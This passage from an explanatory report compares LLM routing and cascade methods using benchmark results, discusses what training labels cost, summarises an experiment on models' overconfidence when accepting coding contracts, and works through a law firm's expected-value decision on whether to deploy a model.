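where q̂ is the model's estimated quality on the question, ĉ is its estimated cost, and λ sets how much quality the firm will give up to save money. With λ = 0.02 and costs of 1 and 10, a question on which the two models have estimated chances of 0.8 and 0.9 goes to the small model, because 0.78 is higher than 0.70. A question with chances of 0.4 and 0.8 goes to the large one, because 0.60 is higher than 0.38.

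Adding the same amount to both estimates doesn't change the router's choice, but a bias in only one of them can. If the small model's chance of answering the second question correctly were overestimated at 0.7, its value would be 0.68 and the router would wrongly choose it. Choosing between models therefore requires estimates that are comparable across models, as well as a good ranking of the questions.

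Dekoninck and colleagues also combined the two approaches in "cascade routing", which can start with any model and move to any other. They simulated quality estimates by adding random noise to the true results of eleven models. These are the average scores over a range of budgets:

| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing single models without looking at the question | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
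| Routing | 83.3 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 84.5 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

With very noisy estimates, the ordinary cascade did worse than a method that ignored the question. Cascade routing did best at every noise level, but it lost most of its advantage over the simple mixture as the noise increased.

Experiments with real estimates showed the same dependence. On software issues from SWE-Bench, cascade routing scored 54.1 with ten models, compared with 40.5 for the simple mixture. The program checked each of these answers with the benchmark's own tests, in effect an answer key. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions, where the estimates came from token probabilities, cascade routing beat the best competing strategy by at most about 1.2 points. The firm is closer to the second case because it has no test for checking a legal memo.

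### Routing benchmarks

Recent benchmarks compare many routers on the same models and questions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several with 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers exceeded GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT and several others did not match GPT-5's accuracy at any setting. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, although it chose from a different set of models.

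The savings are much smaller than FrugalGPT's 98%, but the two figures come from different models, prices and tasks. Li and colleagues suggest much of the gain from routing may come from recognizing broad types of question, such as mathematics or code. In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as choosing the best model for each dataset. On questions that three or fewer models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right only 23% to 25% of the time.

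In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 points. A simple method that looks up similar past questions did about as well as any other. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points when the training data grew from 23,000 to 302,000 labeled questions and the routers were given larger text encoders and more extensive training.

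Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one. This gap overstates what better routing could achieve, because the oracle also counts lucky guesses as correct. If nine models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 92% of the time. Lu and colleagues checked for luck on one benchmark by using the majority result of ten attempts per model. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gap there doesn't come from answers that vary between attempts. This check doesn't rule out luck that repeats across attempts, such as when a model always picks the same option for a bad reason and that option happens to be correct.

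*RouterArena* (2025) also measures whether a router makes the same choice after small changes to a question. In the opening example, a cascade could make the same choice every time and still lose 12 points of accuracy.

### Where the labels come in

A router that runs without labels may have needed many of them during development:

| Method or baseline | Where labels enter |
|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' learned rule | Training on questions with both models' answers graded |
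| Dekoninck and colleagues' simulation | Quality estimates made from the true results |
| Dekoninck and colleagues' SWE-Bench test | The benchmark's own tests check each answer |
| The routers in *The Routing Plateau* | Training and tuning on labeled questions from the same benchmark |
| Best single model | Comparing the models' accuracies on the target task |

A firm needs labels to choose a cascade threshold that reaches 80% accuracy. If it only wants to limit spending, it can choose the threshold without labels by counting how many questions each option would send to the more expensive model.

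*Routing with Generated Data* (2026) distinguishes routers that need questions with answers from those that need only questions. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) notes that many cascades rely on correctness labels. It instead trains its router to predict when models will disagree.

Testing a router on the benchmark that supplied its training labels makes it look better than it would be on a new task. In *LLM Router* (2026), six routers trained on science and engineering questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower on humanities and social science questions than routers trained on a broader set. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three unfamiliar tasks. Two routers trained with full labels averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model gave 64.5%. The paper's own router, which learns from feedback on only the models it chooses,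 reached 66.1%. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost didn't matter.

Training a router can be cheap when the answers are easy to check. Nguyen spent about $25 and two hours per model on RouteLLM, a popular method. For the law firm, 1,000 labeled training questions would cost $1 million before training. Unless the firm already has suitable labels, it would probably do better to start with one strong model and test a simple cascade against it.

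### The contract experiment

A model that decides which tasks to attempt needs an accurate estimate of its chance of success on each one, because a good ranking of the tasks can still lead to bad decisions. Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions by offering models contracts to solve Python problems. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed. Each trial had nine offers, and the model could see its earlier decisions and results.

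To give every offer a 50% chance of success, the researchers collected 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable problems once. Two newer models got slightly modified problem sets. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the problems it would solve would earn $4.50 per trial.

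If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model should accept when p is above 50%. Consider a model whose confidence is 90% on every problem it can solve and 70% on every problem it can't. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it accepts every contract and earns nothing. With a threshold of 80%, it would earn the full $4.50.

The real models' stated chances of success averaged more than 50% throughout, even after they had seen their own failures. Their decisions were nevertheless consistent with those chances. For each level of past profit, a single threshold on the stated chance correctly predicted nearly all of a model's decisions, and the thresholds implied that the models were averse to risk. The main problem was therefore that the models overestimated their chances.

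This is somewhat weak evidence of rational behavior, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same decisions they then used it to explain. A model that accepts nearly everything would fit a low threshold almost perfectly.

Some models still learned to earn more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and earned almost nothing. The higher profits came mostly from declining more contracts, which suggests that a firm could also correct for overconfidence by raising the threshold at which it lets a model act. The firm would need graded results from similar tasks to set that threshold.

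### Deciding whether to deploy

Suppose the law firm requires 80% accuracy, and a label-free estimator with an MAE of 8 points predicts 85%. The prediction exceeds the requirement by 5 points, which is less than the estimator's average error.

If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is the MAE multiplied by √(π/2), or about 10 points. The 80% requirement is then half a standard deviation below the estimate, so there is a 31% chance that the true accuracy is too low. To reduce that chance to 5%, the estimate would have to be about 96.5%.

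The 31% chance of falling short may be too low. If the estimator was 5 points too high on average on the firm's old matters, the corrected estimate is 80% and the chance of falling short is about half. The MAE may also understate the error if it comes from tasks unlike the firm's questions. An MAE of 15 points would by itself raise the chance from 31% to about 39%. The firm can check the normal approximation by counting how often accuracy on held-out tasks was more than 5 points below the prediction.

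The acceptable risk depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose deploying the model is worth $200,000 to the firm if its accuracy is at least 80%, and costs the firm $1 million if it isn't. Deploying then makes sense only if the chance that accuracy is below 80% is less than one in six (about 17%). The last column below shows the value of knowing the true accuracy before deciding, which is the most the firm should spend on labels.

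| Estimated accuracy | Chance of being below 80% | Expected value of deploying now | Most that labels could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | −$630,000 | $62,000 |
| 85% | 31% | −$170,000 | $138,000 |
| 90% | 16% | $10,000 | $159,000 |
| 95% | 7% | $120,000 | $67,000 |

If the estimate is 85%, the firm should not deploy based on it alone, even though it exceeds the requirement. The firm also should not spend $1 million to label all 1,000 questions. Labels are most valuable when the estimate is close to 90%, where deploying and not deploying have nearly the same expected value.

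A sample of 50 labels would cost $50,000. The firm can combine the sample's result with the estimate by weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. At an accuracy of 85%, the estimate carries about as much weight as 13 labels. If 43 of the 50 answers are correct, the combined estimate is 86% and the chance that accuracy is below 80% falls to 9%, so the firm should deploy. The firm should not deploy if only 42 are correct, because the chance is then 18%.

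The expected value of deciding this way is roughly $85,000, which is $35,000 more than the labels cost. With 100 labels, it would be roughly $100,000, about what those labels cost, so the firm should start with the smaller sample.
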